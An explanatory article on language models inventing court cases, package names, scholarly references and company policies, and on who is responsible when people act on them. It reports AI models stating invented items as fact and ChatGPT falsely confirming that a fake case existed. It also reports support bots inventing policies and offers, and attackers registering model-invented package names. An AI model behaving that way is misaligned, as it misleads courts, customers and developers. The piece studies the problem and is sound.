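# Invented citations, policies, package names and references, and the people and systems that act on them

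## What counts as a nonexistent artifact

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.* is a fake court decision that OpenAI's ChatGPT made up, written like a 2018 ruling from a United States federal appeals court. Two lawyers cited it in a New York brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, and a judge fined them for it in June 2023. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the judge attached a copy to the sanctions order as a warning, and that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded the invented text along with everything else.

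Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes describe company policies that no company adopted, recommend software packages that nobody published and cite papers that nobody wrote. People and other programs then act on these invented items. Researchers call false output that a model presents as fact a *hallucination* (some prefer "confabulation"), and invented items are a fairly narrow category of hallucination.

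A *nonexistent artifact* is an item that a model presents as an entry in a record, but that is not in any such record when the model names it. The *record* is the list or collection that determines whether the item exists, such as the law reports for a court decision or a journal index for a paper. The *relying party* is the person, institution or program that acts on the item as if it were real. An *existence check* means looking up the item in the record before anyone acts on it.

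The words "when the model names it" matter because records change. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 2,282 package names that five language models had invented in April 2026. By early November other people had registered 25 of them, at least one with malicious code. Someone who looked up those 25 names in November would have found entries and might have concluded that the models had been right.

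### Neighbouring errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them correct. One was for a supposed 2005 Harvard dissertation on algebraic methods in machine learning. That dissertation is a nonexistent artifact because a library catalogue should list it and doesn't, which a person can check without knowing anything about machine learning. Most false statements by language models don't name a nonexistent artifact. For example, the researchers also asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates, which are ordinary errors about a real man.

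A *misrepresented source* is a real item that someone cites for something it does not contain. Checking that the item exists therefore doesn't catch the error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into nine categories. Some are crude, such as reporting that 50% of participants had side effects when the figure in the source is 30%. Others take some understanding to spot, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media. Such errors long predate chatbots. Liu and colleagues quote a 2015 review of medical journals by Jergas and Baethge, which put their total rate at about a quarter.

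Courts and legal publishers see both problems in the same filings. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to label suspect citations in four ways: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding (the legal point a case decided) attributed to a real case. The fictional citation and case name are nonexistent artifacts, while the fictional quotation and holding misrepresent a decision that anyone can look up.

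References that are partly right are harder to classify. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. In 7,581 of the 24,518 answers, the title and an identifier led to a real paper, but only about half of these had the right author list. In the rest, the model typically gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. Such a reference is wrong but still leads to a real paper, so it seems better to call it damaged than nonexistent.

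Studies differ on what counts as a hallucinated citation. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue, year). Read literally, this includes a citation of a real paper with one invented co-author. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, requires verifiably fabricated details and excludes references that are merely incomplete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, look only for titles that do not exist.

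These choices change the figures considerably. *HALLMARK* (2026) classifies 40 of 72 documented hallucinated citations as plausible but wholly fictional. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), only 6.0% of unverified citations resemble nothing in any index, and 58.3% are labelled "probable real". But *HALLMARK* used cases that investigators had already documented, while the other audit included every citation that missed an automatic matching threshold, many of which probably refer to real papers. Neither figure measures the share of invented references among all those that models write. Topaz and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They found no match in four indexes for the titles given in 55.4% of all answers, and in 35.3% of answers from the five models released in 2026. However, they prompted the models to give a complete reference, and everyday requests may produce fewer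 inventions.

A typing error starts from a real item, such as a package whose name a developer misspells. Attackers were registering common misspellings ("typosquatting") long before language models wrote code. *Slopsquatting* is the newer practice of registering names that models tend to invent. An invented name can look just like a typing error. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, and 54 of them were one character away from a registered package.

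Scholarly references also contain slips and garbled entries. Zhao and colleagues measured how often references matched nothing before chatbots came into wide use, took that as the normal rate of human and technical error, and counted only the later increase above that rate as invented. This method works for a whole literature, but it doesn't show whether a particular unmatched reference came from a model or from a person's mistake.

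Deliberate forgery differs in intent, because the forger knows that the item is false. Intent and origin are much harder to establish than absence. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist, could not explain how they got into the brief, and denied using generative AI to write that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court struck the citations without determining where they came from, and that a tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway. The origin made little difference to the court as relying party, since the cases were missing either way, but it determines whether the incident should count as an AI failure.

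### How a model comes to write one

A language model produces text in small pieces, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Unless someone has connected it to a search tool, it does not look anything up in a law report or a registry. It relies on patterns from its training, which teaches the form of a reference far better than the details of any particular one. Nearly every reference in the training text has authors, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers in a familiar order, but a given little-cited paper may appear there only a handful of times.

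When someone asks a language model for a source on a narrow point, the model has a strong pattern for the format of a citation but a weak one for its contents. It fills in likely details: surnames that occur in the field, a title in the field's vocabulary, a journal that publishes such work, and a year when people were writing about the topic. Each detail fits the ones before it, but nothing in the process requires that a work with all of these details exists.

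*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) analyzes one invented citation. When asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Some of the authors' names belong to real researchers who had published together. The journal is real, and the words "RFM and CLV" open the title of a real paper. GPT-4.1 made up the rest of the title and the numbers.

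Niimi then had the same model recommend 100 computer science papers. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. The model was more accurate on widely cited papers, and above roughly 1,200 citations it reproduced a paper's details almost word for word. As citation counts rose, it got titles and first authors right first, while publication years remained "essentially unlearned". The finding about years may not generalize. Topaz and colleagues found the year correct in 95.8% of the references whose title and identifier led to a real paper, and in 65% of those with a real title but no working identifier. The order in which details are learned seems more likely to generalize, since a real first author followed by invented coauthors is what one would expect if later names are harder to learn.

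Invented package names come about in much the same way. In one of Churilov's examples, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto` and, on the next line, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the longer name exists, and no outsider can register the shorter one because the prefix belongs to an existing project. Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. The models may all have been trained on similar tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name, or they may extend a real naming convention to cases where it doesn't hold. He has not tested either explanation.

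It is less obvious why a model doesn't just say that it has no source. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found internal circuitry that makes the model decline questions by default, and a competing signal that turns this off when a question concerns a familiar name. Asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, the model declined. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" signal, it replied that he plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) also found internal signals that track whether a model recognises an entity, so the idea has support beyond Anthropic's work. Anthropic's researchers caution that their method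 captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem further back, to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

All these results come from models writing from memory. *Retrieval* gives a model documents found by search, so the model at least has a real entry to copy.

### Who keeps the record

For court decisions, the record is the body of published law reports. Publishers such as Westlaw and Lexis collect the decisions, as does the non-profit Free Law Project, which offers free lookup tools. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many invented decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 rulings involving AI-fabricated material, a count taken from researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.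 The database excludes fake citations with no link to AI and includes some cases where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

A company's policies have a much weaker record, because the company writes its own terms, can change them, and may keep some on internal pages. Zhao and colleagues list corporate knowledge bases among the places that lack anything like a citation index. The typical case is a customer-service chatbot that promises something the company never offered. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The company both keeps the record and runs the chatbot, so the customer has to compare two statements from the same firm.

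*Package registries* are public stores of software that a single command can install by name. The main ones are PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code recommend packages that are in neither registry. Churilov puts the rate at 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model. Each registry is the definitive list of what its install command can fetch, so looking up a name shows whether the package exists. But anyone with an email address can add an entry, and neither registry reviews first uploads, so a stranger can publish a package under an invented name within minutes.

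Nobody keeps a complete list of scholarly works. PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar each cover a part, and authors now cite papers that appear in none of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. Topaz and colleagues report that 18 of the 30 references in one published article on urinary surgery were fabricated. A cited reference "exists or it does not", as Zhao and colleagues write, but an index search can't always show which. Their first pass left almost 5% of references unmatched, and many of those were real non-academic sources or titles the software had misread.

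### Who should stop it

People who write about invented items disagree about whose job it is to catch them. Five answers recur:

- Whoever signs a document should check every item in it first. The Florida Supreme Court took this line in May 2026, when it amended its rules to require that filings verify that the authorities they cite exist.
- The business that operates a chatbot should answer for what the chatbot tells customers, including policies it made up.
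- Package registries, and the tools that install from them, should put barriers between an invented name and a working installation.
- Publishers should screen reference lists before a paper enters the literature.
- The companies that make the models should train them to invent less and to decline more often.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. A duty to check does little good if invented items look so ordinary that nobody thinks to check them, so it matters why people accept them. It does even less good when an *agent*, a model that runs commands as well as writing text, installs a package and no person reads the name first. How much to trust lookups depends on what they can prove, given that indexes have gaps and strangers can add entries to registries. A safeguard built for one kind of item may also not work for another. For example, a tool that queries npm doesn't help a customer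 who asks about refunds.

The five answers are compatible. A court can fine a lawyer who files an invented case while the model's maker works on reducing how often it invents them. Using more than one answer is particularly useful for packages because models from four companies share those 104 invented names. Retraining one company's model leaves the others still producing the same names, but PyPI can protect users of all the models by adding a name to its prohibited list.

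## The case for making the signer check: invented court decisions

When a court filing cites an invented case, judges usually hold the person who signed the filing responsible. In American federal courts, the signer's duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is older than chatbots. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision is not existing law, so a brief that relies on one breaks the rule no matter how the decision got there.

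It is also practical to make the signer check, because the signer already has the citation and can look it up on a free website. If the signer doesn't check, the other side's lawyers have to search for a case that doesn't exist, and then the judge's staff have to repeat the search. And because the duty comes with the signature, a court can enforce it without first establishing that anyone used a chatbot, which some lawyers deny.

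### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for lawsuits. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended this limit. Judge Castel set out what they did next in 51 numbered findings in *Mata v. Avianca*.

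Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about 30 years, entirely in state courts. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it answered in general terms without naming a case. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made up cases to fit each request. It gave him only summaries and excerpts, and he quoted from those.

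Schwartz was not allowed to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the original brief or any of its citations.

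Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April they filed eight of the nine, in whole or in part. ChatGPT had written six of the eight. They said they could not find the ninth, *Zicherman*, which the fake *Varghese* opinion cited as precedent. *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that anyone who read the opening passages would have noticed something was wrong.

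Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court two conflicting accounts of this exchange. In May he presented the answer as an assurance that had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

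Schwartz had also searched real databases. He confirmed on Fastcase that two of ChatGPT's cases were real, but he couldn't find *Varghese*. The existence check therefore worked for at least the most famous fake in *Mata*. Schwartz dismissed the result, reasoning that the case might be unpublished, on appeal or hard to access. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched for *Varghese* before filing the brief or only before submitting the copies.

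On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. Because Castel, not Avianca, had raised the question of sanctions, precedent required him to find bad faith, and "poor and sloppy research" would not have been enough. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith by staying silent about the cases he couldn't find, and LoDuca by signing without any inquiry and lying about the vacation. Castel added that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April. Much of what he punished was therefore the cover-up, so *Mata* is a weaker precedent for a plain duty to check than its fame suggests.

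### From bad faith to a duty to check

Under Castel's reasoning, a judge acting on his own initiative might have no grounds to punish a lawyer who checked carelessly but confessed at once. Later courts have narrowed this gap, mostly by using other rules and by treating the failure to check as misconduct in itself.

In England, Mr Justice Ritchie dealt with one such case, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in April. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson then heard it together with a claim against a bank, in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Their ruling of 6 June covers people in LoDuca's position. According to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), the duty to check AI research against authoritative sources applies both to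 lawyers who do the research and to those who rely on a colleague's. The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone under them understands this, and warned that courts will ask whether they did. They spared the two lawyers contempt proceedings, but the New Law Journal (2025) reported that they listed penalties for future cases, including costs orders, referral to a regulator and striking out the case.

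The ruling on managers is a partial concession that individual lawyers do not reliably check what they sign. If they did, their employers would not need a duty of their own.

American appeals courts have continued to focus on the individual filer. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, appointed three judges to study AI in filings. They drafted a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The court received thirteen comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website.

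The court then had to apply those existing rules in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had checked nothing, and ordered her to pay $2,500. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse and that "the same sanctions rules apply" to new technology. Like Castel, she added that a more candid lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction.

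Other federal appeals courts took the same position in early 2026. The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 for invented cases in her own discrimination suit against Frontier Airlines and sent its order to the state's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. In April the same court held in another case that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use" and, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, listed six steps lawyers should take to meet it. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who sits on the same New York court as Castel, ended a case because of repeated fake citations, a far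 heavier penalty than a fine and one that affects the client as well as the lawyer.

The Nebraska Supreme Court has gone furthest in holding that a lawyer's duty to check a brief doesn't depend on whether AI was used. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March 2026, the husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up between drafts. The judges found this implausible but held that it made no difference, because with or without AI "our analysis in this case is ultimately the same". Nebraska's conduct rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of law "knowingly". The court held that a lawyer who fails to review a brief properly and verify its law can meet that standard, which is much stricter than Castel's test. It struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. According to the legal site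 Divorce.law, the court temporarily suspended him in April, after he had withdrawn his denial.

*State v. Smith*, the December 2026 criminal appeal with two fictitious cases of unknown origin, was a harder test of the principle than *Prososki*, where the lawyer's denial of AI use turned out to be false. Nobody has shown that the denial in *Smith* was false. Newsroom America reports that the court still referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. If the rule had covered only AI use, the judges would have had to decide where the two cases came from with only the lawyer's word to go on.

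### How much checking costs

The Nebraska judges wrote in *Prososki* that a simple search would have exposed the errors, and that the state's online library of appellate decisions is free. They are clearly right about invented cases, but less clearly right about the rest of the brief. It had 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026).

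The court's opinion lists 20 problem authorities. Four were cases that did not exist, and six had incorrect citations, which a lookup would probably have caught too. The other ten were real cases, statutes and court rules that the lawyer had misquoted or misdescribed. To catch those, someone has to open each source, search for the quotation and, where the brief misstates a holding, read the decision. Elrod observed that AI errors in filings now often take this form, and most of the errors listed in *Fletcher* are invented quotations attributed to real cases.

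Judges would presumably answer that lawyers should read the cases they cite anyway. That seems fair, but reading a case takes much more work than typing its citation into a search box. The claim that checking takes little effort therefore holds for nonexistent artifacts but is weaker for misrepresented sources.

Courts also disagree about whether to ask for a separate promise. Florida asks for one under its May 2026 rule. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal district court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief since December 2024, stating either that the filer used no generative AI or that a person checked the result. The Fifth Circuit considered such a certificate redundant. *Mata* partly supports the Fifth Circuit's view, since LoDuca had already sworn to the truth of a brief whose cases he had never looked at. But a certificate that mentions invented cases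 might still help a lawyer who, like Schwartz, has never imagined that a chatbot could make one up.

### Whether penalties work

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the offender and "others similarly situated". When Castel settled on $5,000, he was therefore predicting that the lawyers in front of him would not cite invented decisions again and that the amount would be enough to discourage others.

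The best available numbers on everyone else come from Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings. Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded its American entries on 9 October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, and Elrod quoted a later figure in *Fletcher*.

| Date of count | Who filed | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | US lawyers and paralegals | 114 |
| 9 October 2025 | US litigants without a lawyer | 160 |
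| 18 February 2026 | US lawyers | 239 |
| 10 October 2026 | All US filers | 1,492 |
| 10 October 2026 | All filers worldwide | 2,184 |

The first 114 cases involving American lawyers took 28 months to accumulate after *Mata*, and the next 125 took a little over four months. Roughly 1,200 of the 1,492 American cases entered the database in the year to October 2026, although some may be older rulings that Charlotin found late. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better", despite news stories, training courses and judicial warnings.

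The counts can't quite establish that. A fake citation gets into the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the ruling. All of these have probably become more likely since 2023. Opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and a judge who once might have ignored a citation they couldn't find may now demand an explanation. The database still omits fakes that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before a judge comments.

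Attribution adds another error, in the opposite direction. Axis Intelligence's separate tracker listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident, even though its published criteria exclude rulings that don't establish where the false citations came from. The site newswire.nz pointed out the mismatch in an article that Newsroom America carried.

The counts also can't show whether lawyers have become more careful, because nobody records how many filings lawyers write with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers used chatbots for one brief in a hundred in 2023 and one in four in 2026. Use would then have grown 25-fold, and a tenfold rise in fake citations would mean that the typical user had become more careful. The counts are consistent with sanctions working fairly well on a fast-growing group of users, and equally consistent with sanctions doing nothing. They do show that a few well-publicized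 fines did not end the practice.

Repeat offenders offer a more direct test, because they know from experience what can happen. According to Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more. In June 2025, before *Fletcher*, a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case but did not fine her, trusting that she had learned her lesson.

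In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers account for about 12 of the 114 cases. One of them, a family-court lawyer, had four within 30 days. Those four may be weak evidence about deterrence, since he could have filed all the briefs before any judge reacted to the first. Most of the lawyers appear only once, which is mildly encouraging, but many of them had had only a few months to reoffend.

The fines are also small. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), where the order applies the same standards as *Fletcher*, a lawyer who had cited hallucinated cases pointed to his remorse and proposed that he be fined $1,000. Hersh's $2,500 fine was less than a tenth of the roughly $33,000 in legal fees that a lower court had ordered her colleague and their firm to pay, in the same litigation, for suing without a proper investigation. The Fifth Circuit later cancelled that award. A chatbot may save a busy lawyer more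 than $2,500 worth of time in a year.

Larger fines would help only if lawyers knowingly took the risk, and in most of the case histories they don't appear to have done so. Citing an invented case against a competent opponent is very risky, because the opponent is likely to look it up, as Avianca's lawyers did within two weeks. Schwartz testified that it never occurred to him that the cases could be fake. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers in her sample had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. A penalty can't deter lawyers who don't know they are taking a risk, except through news coverage that alerts them to it.

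By 2026 that explanation had become less convincing for lawyers, as Elrod said. Haste and misplaced confidence seem more likely now, and a routine that forces a check before filing would probably do more to counter them than a bigger fine. The problem persists. Oregon's highest court faced fabricated AI citations for the first time in June 2026, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). West Virginia's justices questioned a lawyer that autumn about "fabricated" syllabus points, the formal statements of law that the court attaches to its decisions, according to Dickerson's *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (2026).

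### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn read the orders behind her 114 cases and identified 129 law firms and public offices. Half (65) were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were small. Only two had more than a thousand lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%, with the rest in areas such as bankruptcy and family law. The AI tool is known in only 34 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, and Westlaw's paid AI tools in six.

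Small and solo practices dominate the profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, which explains some of the 90%. She doesn't compare her figure with the share of court filings that such firms produce, so it can't show how much more often they make mistakes. Large firms may also have better ways of keeping a mistake out of a published order. Still, there are good reasons to expect a real difference. A lawyer working alone has no junior colleague to check citations and may not pay for a full research database. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm's subscription didn't cover what he needed.

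This complicates the argument that checking takes little effort. A lookup takes the same effort for everyone, but the lawyers with the least spare time have the most reason to use a chatbot. Pfefferkorn accepts that "the buck stops with the attorney". She adds that companies selling AI to lawyers should not oversell it, citing research by Stanford colleagues that found frequent hallucinations even in specialist legal tools.

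### Who pays when the signer doesn't check

A rule that makes the signer responsible for citations doesn't ensure that the signer checks them. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers exposed the fakes. In *Prososki*, the wife's lawyers did, and they gave the court a chart of examples. In *Fletcher*, the judges put what they called "tremendous effort" into looking for summaries they never found. Judge Castel listed the other side's wasted time and money first among the harms of fake opinions, followed by the court's time. Avianca's lawyers didn't ask for their fees, and the $5,000 penalty went to the court, so the airline paid for the work of exposing the fakes.

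Invented citations also harm clients. Castel pointed out that a client may lose the benefit of arguments based on real precedents. In *Prososki*, the court dismissed the husband's appeal because of what his lawyer filed, after checking the record for obvious errors "in fairness to Jason" and finding none. In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, the court removed the fake citations and the arguments attached to them.

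Judges reply that they can make the signer pay for the checking. A separate opinion in *Prososki* collects examples from other courts, including orders to pay the opponent's legal fees. Such orders rightly put the cost on the signer, but they come only after someone else has done the checking, work only if the signer can pay, and don't recover the time the court has spent.

The reply is least convincing for people who have no lawyer. They filed 160 of the 274 American cases (58%) in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 data. She argues that professional training won't reach them, and that free chatbots are an obvious resource in a country where most people can't afford a lawyer. These litigants have no licence to suspend and no firm whose managers a court could hold to account. Many have little money, and they may not know that court decisions are searchable online or how to tell whether a real decision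 supports their argument.

Courts hold people who represent themselves to the duty to check anyway. Rule 11 covers an "unrepresented party" as well as a lawyer, and the Nebraska Supreme Court addressed its warning to "attorneys and self-represented litigants alike". The justification is that a fake case costs the other side just as much to investigate, whoever files it. In one Missouri appeal, a man without a lawyer submitted 22 fictitious citations and had to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's fees, twice what Judge Castel had ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay.

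Some judges are more lenient. Ropes & Gray describes a Nebraska federal case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer repeatedly used AI and left out the required certificate. The judge let the filing stand because it did not seriously misstate the law, but warned the plaintiff that doing this again could bring sanctions. He first had to check the plaintiff's account of the law himself.

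## The case for holding the operator liable: invented company policies

A lawyer can check a court decision against an independent record, but a customer who doubts what a chatbot says about refunds has no such record, because the company controls both the chatbot and the policy.

The case for making the company pay starts with its control over the chatbot. The company chose the chatbot, decides which documents it draws on, and can test it before launch and read its conversations. It also knows the true policy and saves the wages of the staff the chatbot replaces. If customers had to bear the loss from a wrong answer, the company would have less reason to prevent one. It might even gain when the chatbot wrongly promises a discount, because the promise helps to close the sale and the company can then refuse the discount and keep the full price.

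### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on this side is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about it. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately or "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after the trip.

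Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the two discussed claiming the reduction afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the flight home. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline still did not pay.

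Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal ground, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, supplied one. Negligent misrepresentation is, roughly, a careless false statement that costs money to someone who reasonably relied on it. It has five elements, and Rivers found them all:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's answer was wrong, as the airline's own page showed.
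- The airline had been negligent, in that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt had relied on the answer, and reasonably so.
- The reliance cost Moffatt money, since Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada's best argument against reliance was that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. That seems right, because someone who has just read a clear answer has little reason to look for a second one, and a link inside the answer looks like support for it.

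The airline also argued, without giving reasons, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Some summaries, such as McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, attribute the separate-entity argument to Air Canada, but the phrase is Rivers's own reading of a defence that the airline never developed.

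Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the trip would have cost at the reduced rate. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages should have been C$20 higher based on Rivers's own figures, because he made two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers relied on a general description of an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many customer-service bots at the time chose from answers that staff had written in advance. If Air Canada's was one of those, an employee wrote the mistake and no model invented anything. The decision does not settle this, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents the case as an example of a model filling a gap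 in its knowledge, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Rivers's reasoning applies to either kind of bot because he treated the answer like a mistake on a web page. That makes the ruling easy to extend to language models, but it also means he never had to decide how much care is enough when nobody can read all of a system's possible answers in advance.

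### The Cursor login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that the program logged them out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. No such policy existed, and Sam was an AI bot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the maker of the underlying language model as unknown.

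The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. One customer, quoted in CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions, so he said he was cancelling that day.

Anysphere's cofounder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on as many machines as they liked. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he later said the company now labelled AI replies in its email support and had refunded the developer who raised the issue. The logouts came from a bug that appeared on slow connections.

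The reports don't give the number of cancellations or mention a lawsuit. It is hard to see what a customer could have sued for, since anyone who left could subscribe again. Anysphere bore most of the loss, as supporters of operator liability want, but the loss came from bad publicity. A company whose customers don't post on Hacker News might never have had to correct the bot.

### Why only the company can settle the question

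A Cursor customer who searched the company's website for a one-device rule and found nothing would have had little proof that the rule was invented, because Anysphere had just changed how it handled login sessions. Only someone at the company could have said whether the rule existed.

The company can also make an invented policy real by honouring it, which is impossible with an invented court decision. BMW Toronto, a dealership, did this with a price in June 2026. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* recounts that Zach Giacomelli negotiated by text message to sell his car back to the dealer, not knowing that "Quinn", who was replying, was a chatbot. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79. A salesperson then phoned to say the offer was a mistake and the dealer would pay C$20,000 at most. After a CBC News reporter contacted the dealership, it reinstated the original offer.

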